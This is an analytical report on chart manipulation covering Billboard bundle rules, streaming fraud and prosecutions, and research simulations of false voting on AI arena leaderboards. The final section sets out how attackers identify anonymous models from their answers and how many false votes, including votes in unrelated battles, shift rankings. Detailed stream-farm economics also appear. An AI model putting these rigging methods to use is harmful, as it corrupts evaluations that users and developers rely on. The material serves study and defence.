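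The bundle also had to cost more than the merchandise alone, by at least $3.49, the lowest price at which an album could count towards the charts. In the example in Exclaim!'s *Billboard changes rules for bundled album sales*, a $40 shirt had to cost at least $43.49 with the album. That difference is less than 9%, and Headline Planet warned that coupons or free shipping could offset it.

Finally, artists could sell merchandise bundles only through their own official web stores. This rule would have excluded Shop.com regardless of what its owner had told its members. But it also meant the sales came from a shop run for the artist, who had the most to gain from inflated figures.

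The new conditions did not apply to ticket bundles, since Billboard counted only the albums that ticket buyers redeemed. Headline Planet objected that people who had already paid for the album in their ticket price had little reason to refuse it. Old albums had jumped back up the chart several times when new tickets went on sale. Headline Planet suggested that Billboard publish the share of each album's sales that came from bundles. This would have worked much like the dagger on the New York Times bestseller list, but Billboard tightened eligibility instead.

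### Making the buyer choose

On 13 July 2020 Billboard acknowledged that the January rules had "fallen short of the intended goal of accurately reflecting consumer intent". Its announcement gave no figures on how buyers had behaved. Malt (2020) interpreted the July change as an attempt to close loopholes that the January rules had exposed (*Billboard updates album bundle rules (again)*).

Under the replacement rule, which took effect on 9 October 2020, an album sold with a ticket or merchandise counts only if the buyer adds it to the basket as a separate item, not if it is included in a single price. The January rules had instead required that buyers be able to refuse the album.

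Suppose 10,000 fans want a shirt and 2,000 of them also want the album. If every shirt comes with the album, the chart records 10,000 sales. If the shop also sells the shirt alone, the figure depends on how many of the other 8,000 notice the cheaper option and think it's worth saving $3.49. If the album is an optional extra, the figure should be close to 2,000, though it may be somewhat higher because the rule lets artists discount the album.

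The principle is that a chart should count an item only if the buyer chose it. Malt considers the objection that shirt and ticket sales do show an artist's popularity, and replies that the Billboard 200 ranks recordings, while Billboard has a separate chart for artists. A similar mismatch arises on an AI arena if voters judge one version of a model and the company releases another.

Billboard also changed when a sale counts. Artists had been selling physical records before they were made and giving buyers an instant download, which Billboard counted as a sale immediately. Malt describes how Ariana Grande and Justin Bieber offered a signed CD of their charity single only in the last 24 hours of the chart week. Billboard counted up to four copies per person, which gave fans a reason to buy four. Under the new rule, a physical record counts in the week the seller ships it, and the accompanying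 download does not count as a digital sale.

### Sales before and after

Grande's *Positions*, released three weeks after the rule took effect, opened with 174,000 units, 52% fewer than *Thank U, Next* the year before (360,000). The Tufts Daily's *The weekly rewind bundles be gone* (2020) presents this fall as a sign of the rule's drastic impact. But both totals include streams, which the rule did not affect, and fans may have liked *Thank U, Next* more. Grande also released *Positions* with little warning, partly because of the new rules.

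The wider sales figures are mixed. A review on Radio X's website, apparently reprinted from Billboard, concluded that counting physical records only when they shipped had probably weakened first-week totals for stars who sell many of them. It also reported fewer top-ten debuts. Yet Adele's *30* sold 839,000 copies in its first week in 2021, the highest sales debut in four years according to the public radio station Michigan Public (2022). Space FM reports that total American album sales rose in 2021 for the first time in a decade. Vinyl outsold CDs that year and evidently affected total sales more than the loss of bundles did.

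Billboard applied the bundling rule to every album at once, so there is no control group of similar albums that could still use bundles. The pandemic had also stopped most concert tours in 2020, which would have reduced ticket bundles under any rule. Researchers could compare artists who had relied on bundles with artists who had relied on streams, but the artists who sold many ticket bundles also lost the most when touring stopped. Comparing the same albums in a country whose rules had not changed would help if the pandemic affected record sales there similarly.

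If Luminate, which supplies Billboard's data, kept separate records of bundled sales, it could recalculate the 2018 and 2019 charts without them and see which albums would not have reached number one. The recalculation would not show how many bundle buyers would have bought the album by itself.

### What labels did next

Labels had other ways to raise an album's sales total, and several became more prominent after the ban. Luminate counted the physical versions on sale of each top-ten album, treating each barcode as a separate version. The average was 3.3 in 2019 and 2.8 in 2020, but reached 8.9 by 2023, according to RouteNote's *The era of album variants*. Travis Scott's *Utopia* reached number one in 2023 with 84 versions, while a Fall Out Boy album with 116 reached only number six.

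The timing fits a move from bundles to multiple editions, but Luminate's count starts in 2019, too late to show whether the number of editions was already rising. The vinyl revival and the popularity of Korean pop, whose fans collect many versions of the same CD, would also have raised the number.

Billboard's shipping rule stopped sellers from counting records before they existed, but it also let them choose the week in which sales counted. An artist who takes 10,000 orders a week for ten weeks and ships them all together gets 100,000 sales in one chart week. Taylor Swift's *Evermore* sold 192,000 copies in the week in 2021 when its vinyl edition shipped, months after the album's first release. Signed CDs gave her *Fearless (Taylor's Version)* a similar lift. In Michigan Public's *Benson Boone and Karol G can't displace Morgan Wallen on the charts* (2025), the NPR critic Stephen Thompson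 says that Travis Scott "perfected this move" with *Days Before Rodeo* in 2024.

Thompson also describes how Swift released several digital editions of *The Tortured Poets Department* in 2024, in the week that a rival, Kanye West, was due to enter the chart. Each edition had its own bonus track and cost $4.99, the lowest price at which a sale then counted toward the chart.

All these sales pass the test of choice, since a fan who buys the same album in six colours has chosen it six times. The test concerns what the buyer wanted and doesn't limit how many copies one person buys or when the seller ships them. Billboard stopped counting single-price bundles, so bundling did fall. Whether manipulation as a whole fell is much less certain, because that depends on how one regards tactics that Thompson calls "standard operating procedure" for major acts.

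### Fan packs and the rules in force now

In May 2023 Billboard began counting some bundles toward its album chart again, under the name "fan packs". A fan pack combines merchandise with a physical album, and the buyer no longer has to add the album separately. Stereogum's *Billboard Introduces "Fan Packs," Re-Allowing Controversial Bundles On Album Chart* lists the conditions. An album can have only two packs, the same store must also sell each item separately, and Billboard and Luminate must approve the packs in advance. Packs cannot include tickets or downloads.

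Billboard had thus returned to something close to its January 2020 test, with a cap and prior approval added. To support the change, it cited a Luminate survey in which 48% of Generation Z listeners wished artists offered more merchandise, according to Radio X's *Billboard introduces fan packs to album charts* (2023). The survey shows demand for merchandise but provides little evidence about whether people who buy it also want the album.

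Luminate also restricted who could report these sales. Under its *Fan Pack Sales Reporting Requirements* (2023), a store must sell music by more than one artist and submit four consecutive weeks of data before its sales count. A label therefore cannot open a shop for a single launch and report from it directly.

In early 2025 Billboard tightened the rules on sales from artists' own stores. Whiskey Riff's *Billboard just cracked down on bots chart manipulation* (2025) lists the changes:

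| Practice | Rule since early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cheap downloads from an artist's own store | Minimum price of $7.99 for exclusive digital albums |
| Cheap physical albums | Minimum of $7.99 for a CD or cassette and $15.99 for vinyl |
| Many exclusive digital editions | No more than four over the life of an album |
| New digital editions in the middle of the first week | Seller must offer them for pre-order or wait for a later week |
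| Downloads that nobody opens, or that bots buy | Buyer must redeem the download, with a check to block bots |
| Unusual surges in physical shipments | Store must provide tracking and data on buyers' locations |
| Repeated false reports from a store | Possible suspension of at least 90 days after three in a year |

The higher minimum raised the price fans paid for each of Swift's cheap editions by 60%. It discourages the seller less, because the seller keeps much of the extra money. A price floor works better against artists who would otherwise sell albums for almost nothing or secretly buy their own.

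The limit of four covers only digital editions. In October 2025, Swift's *The Life of a Showgirl* opened with 4.002 million units, the most since electronic counting began in 1991. Michigan Public (2025) reports that 1.334 million of them were vinyl copies. RouteNote cites a count of 38 versions of the album. Releasing multiple editions has helped slightly less since January 2026, when Billboard began giving streams more weight.

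Billboard has treated its newest format more cautiously. Since October 2026 it has counted "smart media" albums, collectibles with a chip or code that opens the music on a phone. Each counts as only half a unit on the Billboard 200 (Houghton, 2026, *Billboard, Luminate Add NFC and Smart Media to Charts*). An album can have at most two such versions, and both must come from approved suppliers.

The default has also changed, as Luminate's *About the Charts* states that any tactic or product the rules do not mention is ineligible. A label planning to sell albums with energy drinks would first need to find them on the permitted list. Billboard and Luminate have to keep that list up to date, and they review it every quarter. But the detailed rules require a login, so a member of the public who doubts a number one must ask for access before checking which sales should have counted.

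## What streaming data and prosecutions show about stream farming

Anyone who fakes album sales has to buy the albums. Fake streams are much cheaper because a music service usually counts a play once a song has run for 30 seconds, whether or not anyone is listening. Streams supplied 97% of the units that put "Golden" at number one in Britain, so someone who can fake plays can do much to push a song up the chart. But plays also earn royalties, and much stream farming has nothing to do with the charts.

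### How stream farms work and who pays for them

According to the Centre national de la musique's *Stream manipulation* (2023), a study the French government commissioned at parliament's request, some operators run large numbers of accounts that are free or paid for with stolen or virtual cards. Others take over real subscribers' accounts or infect people's computers. Customers can find sellers of fake streams through an ordinary search engine. Some promotion agencies place songs on playlists that bots play on a loop, and an artist who hires one may not know that the streams are fake.

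The study lists several kinds of customer for false plays. Established artists want to hold a chart position or reach a first-week target. Newcomers hope to influence recommendation algorithms, playlist editors and labels. Other people upload tracks of 35 or 45 seconds, just long enough to count as a play, and collect the royalties. Someone may also buy plays for a competitor's song in the hope that the service will remove it. Services have trouble ruling this out because they usually cannot identify who ordered false plays.

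Royalty fraud works because Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide their royalties in proportion to plays, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. Suppose a service has $1 million to share and honest listeners make 100 million plays, so each play earns one cent. If a farm's bots add two million plays, the farm collects about $19,600 that would otherwise have gone to other artists.

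This sum is the same whether the bots play one song or 100,000 songs, but the effect on a chart is very different. Two million extra plays in a week could lift one song a long way, but 20 extra plays for each of 100,000 songs would lift none of them. A chart manipulator therefore has to concentrate plays on a song that everyone can see, while a royalty fraudster would prefer to avoid attention.

The two frauds overlap because plays bought for a chart position also earn royalties. *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion "fraudulent" music streams last year* (Ross, 2026) reports that Apple Music withheld about $17 million for those plays in 2025, or 0.85 cents a play. At that rate, the 1,000 subscriber plays that make up one American album unit would earn $8.50 if nobody caught them. A label that secretly bought its own records recovered only part of the price, but a label that farms streams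 could recover more than it spends.

### How much false streaming the services find

The French study collected figures from three services for all plays in France in 2021. More recent figures come from Apple and from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). RouteNote puts Apple's fraudulent plays at under 0.5% of listening.

| Service and period | Plays judged false | Share of what |
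|---|---|---|
| Spotify, 2021 | 1.14% | All plays in France |
| Qobuz, 2021 | 1.6% | All plays in France |
| Deezer, 2021 | 2.6% | All plays in France |
| Deezer, 2025 | 8% | All plays on the service |
| Deezer, 2025 | Up to 85% | Plays of fully AI-generated tracks |
| Apple Music, 2025 | Under 0.5% | All listening |

These figures cover only the plays each service detected, and the services use different methods. In the French study, Spotify looked for odd patterns in a track's plays, while Qobuz and Deezer looked for odd behaviour by users. Qobuz flagged unusually long or intense listening, which devoted fans also do, and the study acknowledges that checking users produces some false alarms. When Deezer judged a user fraudulent, it deleted every play from that account on that day, including any honest ones.

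These figures don't establish that false streaming on Deezer tripled between 2021 and 2025, because the first covers only France and better detection can raise the number without any change in fraud. One service in the study introduced an algorithm in early 2022 that detected significantly more false streams. Beatdapp, which sells fraud detection, has suggested that around 10% of streams worldwide are false, but IMPALA, which represents independent labels in Europe, calls such estimates uncertain in its *Streaming manipulation guidance for members*.

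Deezer's 85% also needs care. In August 2025 Michigan Public reported a figure of about 70% and explained that Deezer had removed AI-generated songs from its recommendations to see how many people would seek them out. This took away many of the genuine plays the songs might have had, so the share of false plays would have risen even if bot activity had not changed.

AI-generated tracks make up only 1 to 3% of plays on Deezer. If 85% of those are false, they amount to between 0.9% and 2.6% of all plays, or roughly a tenth to a third of the false plays that Deezer detected. Most of the fraud it found therefore involved other music. (This combines fraud rates from 2025 with a listening share from 2026, so it is only a rough guide.)

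On Spotify in 2021, 85% of detected false plays went to songs outside the 10,000 most played in France, and only 0.25% of plays of the top ten songs were false. Deezer's figures were similar, at 82% and 0.65%. Most detected farming was probably meant to earn royalties rather than chart positions, though chart manipulators may also be better at avoiding detection. Within Spotify's top 10,000, 96% of the false plays went to new releases. That fits campaigns to launch a record, but the study counted songs as new until they were three years old.

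Qobuz showed the opposite pattern, with 13.3% of plays of its top ten judged false. It is a much smaller service, so a few busy accounts could distort the play counts of its most popular songs. Its method may also have misclassified fans who replayed a favourite song as bots.

Thiellay (2023) acknowledged in *Fake streams, real phenomenon* that Amazon Music, Apple Music and YouTube supplied no data. The French Senate has since listed stream fraud among the subjects that need new studies.

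### What a false chart unit costs

The cost of adding one unit to a chart is

cost per unit = plays per unit × cost per play.

The compiler sets the first number. Free plays cost an attacker less, since there is no subscription to pay for, but the charts require more of them:

| Chart | Subscriber plays per unit | Free plays per unit | Free plays are the cheaper route if each costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
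| British singles, 2026 | 100 | 600 | 1/6 of a subscriber play |
| American albums, 2025 | 1,250 | 3,750 | 1/3 of a subscriber play |
| American albums, 2026 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2/5 of a subscriber play |

The British and American ratios between free and paid plays can be compared directly, but the numbers of plays cannot, since an album unit stands for a whole album. Britain discounts free plays much more heavily than America does, so someone with a farm of free accounts gains less there.

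Billboard once counted any 1,500 streams as an album unit, whether the plays came from subscribers or free users. It later gave free plays less weight, then narrowed the gap in January 2026. Billboard wanted the January change to reflect the growth of streaming revenue, but an attacker now needs 20% fewer subscriber plays or 33% fewer free plays to fake an album unit. Relix's *Billboard charts to increase streaming weight in 2026* reports that the new ratio also applies to the Hot 100 singles chart.

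YouTube thought Billboard's new rates still gave free streams too little weight. On 17 December 2025, the day after Billboard announced them, YouTube said it would soon stop supplying data for the American charts after more than a decade of doing so, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Billboard just made free streams worth more on its US charts*. YouTube presented the decision as a matter of fairness, though Engadget's *Billboard's charts are increasingly weighted towards on-demand streaming* noted that the company had its own interests to promote. If Billboard counted free plays equally with paid ones, an album unit would take 1,000 free plays instead of 2,500, so a farm of free accounts would need 60% fewer plays. But a chart without YouTube leaves out a great deal of honest listening, so a compiler that relies on services for its data cannot choose its weights purely to deter fraud.

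Weights are also a fairly weak defence compared with a limit on repeat plays. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran a stream farm from 2017 to 2024. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes an email in which Smith calculated that he had 1,040 bot accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day, or 4,452 a week.

The runner-up to "Golden" needed 205,000 more subscriber plays to reach number one. At Smith's rate of 636 plays per account per day, 46 subscriber accounts could have produced them in a week. It would have taken about 276 free accounts, because the British chart counts six free plays as one subscriber play. A service would probably notice an account that played one song 636 times a day. If a chart counted at most ten plays of a song per account per day, the job would take about 2,900 subscriber accounts.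 A limit of one would raise that to about 29,000, which is more than 600 times the number needed without a limit and a far larger increase than the sixfold one from the discount on free plays.

Melon, South Korea's largest music service, adopted a limit of this kind in 2020, when it replaced its hourly chart with one that covered the previous 24 hours and counted each listener once a day for each song. As a result, someone who played a song all afternoon had no more influence on the chart than someone who played it once. Whether that is unfair depends on whether a chart should measure how many people like a song or how much they like it.

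### Britain's limits on dominant artists

In March 2017, after Ed Sheeran released *÷*, his songs filled 16 of the top 20 places on the British singles chart because people were playing the whole album and the chart counted every track. From July that year, the Official Charts Company allowed each lead artist only their three most popular songs in the Top 100. It also halved the weight of streams for songs that had been on the chart for at least ten weeks and had fallen for three weeks in a row.

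Both rules were meant to make room for new songs and other artists, and nobody had accused Sheeran of fraud. The rules still hinder attackers a little. A farm that plays an entire album can gain its artist at most three places on the chart. At the current rates, a declining song whose plays are given half weight needs 200 subscriber plays or 1,200 free ones per unit, so it takes twice as many false plays to keep it on the chart.

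Neither rule protects much against the usual attack, which pushes one new song. The cap also removes an honest artist's fourth most popular song, even if it outsold everything on the chart except that artist's top three. The added variety may justify this, and an arena might limit how many models one company can enter for the same reason, but the cap makes the chart a less accurate record of what people played.

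### Removing plays and charging for them

Services' first response to false plays is to delete them. In the French study, Spotify said it removed the plays, froze the royalties and corrected its charts. Another service left suspicious plays out of the charts while it investigated, which protects the ranking before there is a final verdict. The Official Charts Company, which also compiles the French charts, added its own checks in France in 2022. Chart compilers can exclude sales and plays they distrust, but the services see much more of what each listener did.

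Deletion takes away the farmer's reward but adds no penalty. Spotify therefore charges €10 a month for each track on which it detects artificial streaming at scale. FUGA, which distributes music for labels, says Spotify bills the distributors. Most of them planned to pass the charge on to their customers, according to Hypebot.

A €10 charge per track hurts stream farmers more when they spread their plays over more songs. Smith's bots made 80.9 million plays in a single month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). He owned hundreds of thousands of songs. If he had spread the plays evenly over 200,000 of them, each would have had about 400 plays, worth $2 at his own estimate of half a cent per play. The charge is more than five times that. Ignoring his other costs, he would have lost money if each track had more than about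 a 15% chance of being detected. For a label that buys a million plays of one song, worth $5,000 in royalties, the same charge is trivial.

Apple's penalty grows with the size of the fraud. HipHop-N-More's *Apple Music to impose double penalty over streaming frauds* (2026) reports that Apple has doubled its fines from between 5 and 25% of the fraudulent royalties to between 10 and 50%, and it also withholds the royalties themselves. If the fine is a fraction f of the royalties, a farmer with no other costs breaks even when the chance of detection is

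p = 1 / (1 + f).

Under the old maximum fine of 25%, Apple had to catch 80% of fraud to make it unprofitable, and under the new maximum it has to catch 67%. Real farms also pay for accounts and computers, so the true figures are lower, but the fines would deter few people unless Apple caught most of them. Apple has said that manipulation fell by 30% after it first introduced penalties, but some farmers may have moved to other services or learned to avoid detection, which would also have lowered Apple's figures.

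Spotify has also stopped paying royalties on songs with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. CREATe's *Rethinking Royalties* (2023) describes aims that include tackling fraud and changing what acts with few streams earn. The minimum works against people who upload vast numbers of tracks and collect pennies from each. It would hardly have affected Smith, whose songs could each have reached nearly 5,000 plays a year in the example above. Engadget's *Spotify confirms it won't offer payouts for songs with fewer than 1,000* reports Spotify's statement that the affected songs earned an average of $3 a year. Any one honest musician therefore loses little, but beginners bear the loss whether or not they have cheated.

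The €10 charge poses a more serious risk to beginners. Hypebot reported that it applied only when at least 90% of a track's plays were artificial. An unknown singer with 500 real plays would reach that level with 4,500 false ones, which a rival or a careless promotion agency could easily buy. A star with a million real plays would need nine million false ones. The threshold makes Spotify less likely to punish someone over a few artificial plays, but it gives the most protection to artists with large audiences.

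Services and music industry bodies also signed a voluntary code of best practice on stream manipulation in 2019. IMPALA now wants it updated urgently. In 2023 the French study recommended a new charter with regular audits, duties to warn others about suspicious activity, and contractual penalties. No published study seems to have tested whether the 2019 code reduced fraud. A voluntary code could not bind someone like Smith, who had already agreed to contracts that banned false streaming.

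### The Korean and American cases

South Koreans call chart manipulation *sajaegi*, a word for buying up goods in bulk. A 2016 change to the country's music industry law made it a crime for labels and distributors, punishable by up to two years in prison. In June 2024 prosecutors in Seoul indicted 11 people, including heads of entertainment agencies. They alleged that the group had used about 500 virtual computers and more than 1,600 people's personal details to play 15 songs around 1.7 million times between December 2018 and December 2019.

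That comes to about 115,000 plays per song, the kind of concentration a chart campaign requires. Averaged over the year, each identity accounted for only about three plays a day. If the group spread its plays that evenly, a limit on repeat plays would have hindered it less than it would have hindered Smith's bots. But chart campaigns normally come in bursts, which a daily limit would restrict. The indictment came four and a half years after the last of these plays, far too late to correct any charts they might have affected.

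Smith's case took a similar amount of time. According to the indictment, a distributor first warned him about suspicious plays in March 2018. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects songwriters' royalties from American streaming services, stopped paying him in 2023, and prosecutors charged him in 2024. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case* (Curcio, 2026) reports that he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. The indictment had alleged more than $10 million.

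On 6 October 2026 Judge John Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for closer to four years. His lawyers had asked for no prison term, arguing that the publicity was already a deterrent. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) calls Smith's conviction the first of its kind in the US. In a comparable earlier case, a Danish court imposed 18 months and an appeal court raised the sentence to two years, according to heise online's *AI streaming fraud*.

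The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the American court that people farm streams because they see little legal risk. Smith's sentence may change that view somewhat. But prosecutors proved his fraud partly with emails in which he discussed it, and they could trace millions of dollars to him. Someone who pays to push one song up the chart may leave much less money to trace.

### Where the fraud moved

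Smith's emails show directly how one farmer responded to a defence. In December 2018 he told two associates that they needed "a TON of songs fast" to get around the services' new fraud policies. In May 2019 he complained that if one song got too many plays, "it comes down". He had far too few recordings of his own, so he turned to an AI music company, which agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for at least $2,000.

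The checks on individual songs therefore protected the charts but not the royalty pool. If Smith's 80.9 million monthly plays had all come from subscriber accounts and gone to one album, they would be worth more than 18,000 American album units a week at today's rates. But Smith spread them over hundreds of thousands of songs, which made them useless for reaching a chart. A chart manipulator cannot spread plays out this way and has to use more accounts with fewer plays from each, which costs more.

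Family plans make that option cheaper because they cost less per person than individual subscriptions, and Smith usually bought them. In the French study, family plans accounted for 54% of the false plays that Deezer detected. A compiler could give plays from family plans less weight, but this would also discount real families' listening.

Smith also moved between distributors. One announced in October 2018 that it would remove his music. By March 2019 he was working with another, and a streaming service told it that he was suspected of fraud. In 2023 he promised yet another distributor that he would not manipulate streams. Each removal delayed him, but he could start again as long as the next distributor believed him.

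Streaming services have since begun removing tracks in bulk. Spotify has deleted more than 75 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'*. In July 2026 Deezer said it would take down AI-generated tracks that farmers use for fraud, along with any that nobody had played for six months. Removals reduce the supply of songs that Smith depended on, but AI tools can replace them quickly. Deezer was receiving about 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day. IMPALA says that manipulation used to be concentrated on new releases but now occurs throughout a record's life and increasingly involves flooding services with music.

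Removing tracks can also hurt innocent artists. When a service accused Smith in 2019, he demanded proof and said he had "worked with promotion companies who claim to be legitimate". He was lying, but an honest musician whose agency had secretly bought plays could truthfully say the same. When customers tell TuneCore, a distributor used by many independent artists, that they bought no plays, it replies that Spotify has found a high number of artificial ones. Spotify keeps its detection method secret so that farmers cannot learn to evade it, but this also leaves innocent artists with little evidence to contest.

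## What simulations show about false votes on AI arenas

A stream farmer can play one song as often as the service allows. Someone who casts false votes on an AI arena has less control, because the site chooses the two models and hides their names until after the vote. An attacker has to recognise which model wrote an answer, and may have to wait a long time for the right model to appear. Researchers have tested both steps, using simulations based on past votes for the second.

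### Recognising an anonymous model

Arena discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name, so attackers need another way to identify a model. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could do this from other differences between answers. They collected answers from 22 models on the leaderboard and trained simple programs to distinguish one target model's answers from the rest. Half of the test answers came from the target, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. With well-chosen questions, the programs were right more than 95% of the time. Using only the length of an answer, they were right about 70% of the time.

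The attacker in that test could choose the question, as visitors to Arena do. If the operator supplied the questions instead, that would probably not restore anonymity on arenas that compare pictures. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) took 280 prompts from an existing image leaderboard and generated more than 150,000 pictures with 19 models. They could name the model behind a picture about 87% of the time, compared with about 5% for random guessing. They confused two sizes of the same model in only about 3% of cases. The study did not simulate any votes.

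Identifying a model from its text seems harder when the attacker cannot choose the question. Fleisig and colleagues tried to pick out a target model's answers in Arena's public data, where a quarter of the answers they tested came from the target. Their most confident identifications were right more than 80% of the time for most models whose weights anyone can download, but only 40 to 50% of the time for three OpenAI models. On a live arena with about 300 models, a typical target would write far less than a quarter of the answers, so a larger share of these identifications would be wrong.

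Min and colleagues have come closest to a live test, with a small check on Arena itself in which they cast no votes. They collected 360 answers from three models, and their program picked the right model out of 25 for 328 of them, or 91%. A company promoting its own model could recognize that model's answers more easily than any of these researchers, because it controls how the model writes and can keep a record of what it wrote.

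### Why 696 votes took 45,000 interactions

Huang, Nasr and colleagues then estimated how many false votes would change the ranking. Their team included the Arena founders Angelopoulos, Chiang and Stoica, and Arena provided the simulation software. They used data from 1,670,250 past votes by 477,322 users on 129 models. The simulated attacker voted for the target model whenever it seemed to be present, and otherwise did nothing.

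Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes. That is not many more than the few hundred copies with which Julian Beauchamp could put a single in the Top 50. But Beauchamp's buyers could walk into a shop and ask for the right record. The attacker needed about 45,000 interactions, meaning prompts sent to the site whether or not a vote followed. If every model is equally likely to appear, a battle between two of 129 models includes the target with probability 2/129, or about 1.55%. So

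45,000 × 2/129 ≈ 698,

which is almost exactly the number of votes reported. One person sending 100 prompts a day would need 450 days.

The table gives a selection of the results. In the row for first to second place, the attacker was pushing the model down.

| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
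| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |
| 129th to 79th | 2,443 | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The number of false votes needed to overtake the next model depends on the score gap and on how many votes the model being promoted already has. For the second-placed model, which had 20,071 votes, 696 extra wins would raise its score by roughly ten points. The model in tenth place in September 2026 had 24,064 votes and a score of 1492. By the same rough estimate, about 800 false wins would have lifted it to 1502, level with fourth place. A new model with 3,000 votes would need only about 100 for the same gain.

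The false-vote figures probably leave out votes cast for the wrong model by mistake, since the published count of 696 is close to the number of times the target model actually appeared. The simulated detector missed the target in 5% of the battles where it was present and wrongly flagged it in 5% of the battles where it was absent. In every thousand battles, the target would be present about 15 times and absent about 985 times, so there would be around 49 false alarms. An attacker would then vote for the wrong model about three times as often as for the right one. These mistaken votes would be scattered across many models and would largely cancel out, but the attacker would still have to cast them.

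Less accurate detection did not make the attack much harder in the simulation. Raising the last-placed model by 50 places took 1,246 votes with a perfect detector and 1,383 with one that was right 90% of the time. The number of interactions needed rose from 80,000 to 100,000.

Arena now has more than twice as many models, so each one appears less often. If 300 models were equally likely to appear, it would take about 104,000 interactions for a given model to appear 696 times. New and leading models would take fewer because they get extra battles.

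### How votes on other models help

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears skips more than 98% of the battles. Min and colleagues found that votes in those other battles can also be used to raise the target's ranking.

It works because of how the Bradley–Terry method fits its scores. For each model, the method makes the number of wins that the scores predict equal to the number the model really has:

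sum over all opponents of (battles fought × predicted chance of winning) = actual wins.

Suppose that models A, B and C have each fought 100 battles against each of the other two and won half of them, so all three have the same score. An attacker who wants to promote A adds 20 votes for B over C. B now has more wins than its old score predicted, and C has fewer, so B's score rises and C's falls. The predicted wins match the actual totals again when B is about 20 points above A and C is about 20 points below. A's score doesn't change, because its even record against B now counts for more and its even record against C counts for less, and the two effects cancel. But A now ranks above C, although it took part in none of the new battles.

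A has also fallen behind B. This would not matter to the attacker if B had already been well ahead of A, or more than 20 points behind. With 129 models in the ranking, many battles are like that.

Min and colleagues compared the two approaches in their simulations, using target models that started at around 92nd place on average. They assumed that the attacker knew the names of both models in every battle. The ranges in the table cover different versions of each approach:

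| Battles the attacker entered | Places gained by targeting one model | Places gained by using all battles |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0–1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 2–5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 12–13 | 21–22 |

With 20,000 battles, target-only voting gained about four places on average and voting on everything gained about ten. Min and colleagues use "votes" for what Huang, Nasr and colleagues call interactions, so these figures are easy to misread beside the earlier ones. In 20,000 battles among 129 models, the target would appear only about 310 times, so target-only voting gained its four places with about 310 useful votes, while voting on everything could use up to 20,000 to gain ten. Voting on everything therefore gains more per prompt but much less per false vote. Which attack is easier depends on whether a site makes it harder to send prompts or to cast votes.

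Huang, Nasr and colleagues also let their attacker vote at random whenever the target model was absent, but this made little difference. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 192,000 interactions with random votes and 206,000 without them.

Voting in all battles also makes an attack less dependent on how often the site shows the target. In one test, Min and colleagues assumed that the target appeared in none of the 20,000 new battles. Voting in all of them still raised the target by five or six places, while target-only voting gained nothing.

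### How the number grows with the size of the arena

A larger arena should be harder to manipulate, because each false vote is a smaller share of the total. To measure how much harder, Fleisig and colleagues added as many as 10,000 false votes to a set of just over 100,000 votes on 55 models. They again assumed that the attacker could identify the models.

The best method raised one model by 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models rose by more than ten. Eight models could reach the top five. A simpler rule, which doesn't require recalculating the scores before each vote, raised models by at most 15 places but brought 15 models into the top five. Rises of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models that started between second and fourth were the hardest to move.

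Models rose most easily when many others had slightly higher scores. This would make the crowded top of Arena's present ranking a tempting target. The number of places gained can also exaggerate an attack's effect, because passing ten models that are practically tied may take a smaller change in score than passing one with a clear lead.

To test the effect of dataset size, Fleisig and colleagues repeated the simulation on datasets from a quarter to twice the original size, with the attacker always controlling about 10% of the votes. The attacker's gains stayed roughly the same, so the number of false votes needed grew in proportion to the total. For the larger datasets they had to reuse existing votes, which cannot reproduce everything that changes when a real arena grows.

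Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. If the proportion holds, a rise of two or three places that took 2,000 false votes in the experiment would take about 100,000 there. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the test, which stopped at about 200,000 votes. Arena's code and search leaderboards are about as large as the dataset in the experiment, so the original figures may apply more directly to them.

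The 696 votes that took a model to first place in a dataset of 1.67 million are far fewer than 100,000, again mostly because the two figures use different units. Those 696 votes required 45,000 interactions, or 2.7% of the dataset, which is close to the 2% that Fleisig and colleagues found for a small rise.

The total number of votes on a leaderboard also matters less for a new model. An attacker who votes directly for a model with 3,000 votes has to outweigh only those 3,000, even if the other models have collected millions. A large arena therefore best protects models whose ranks have settled, and a new model's rank can remain easy to move just when it attracts the most attention.

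### Rankings that depend on a few honest votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how few votes they could remove from an arena's records to change which model came first. They did not simulate an attacker. Checking every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the leader's advantage, removed the most influential ones and fitted the scores again. Refitting confirmed the changes they report, though an even smaller set of votes might have been enough.

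Removing two votes from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, or 0.003% of the data, moved OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, a later version of the same model. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to the models in 43rd and 45th place. The scores had predicted easy wins, so each loss lowered its score more than a loss to an equal would have. Removing three votes replaced one of the models in the top five.

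This result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were tied, since a lead that two votes can reverse is not good evidence that one model is better.

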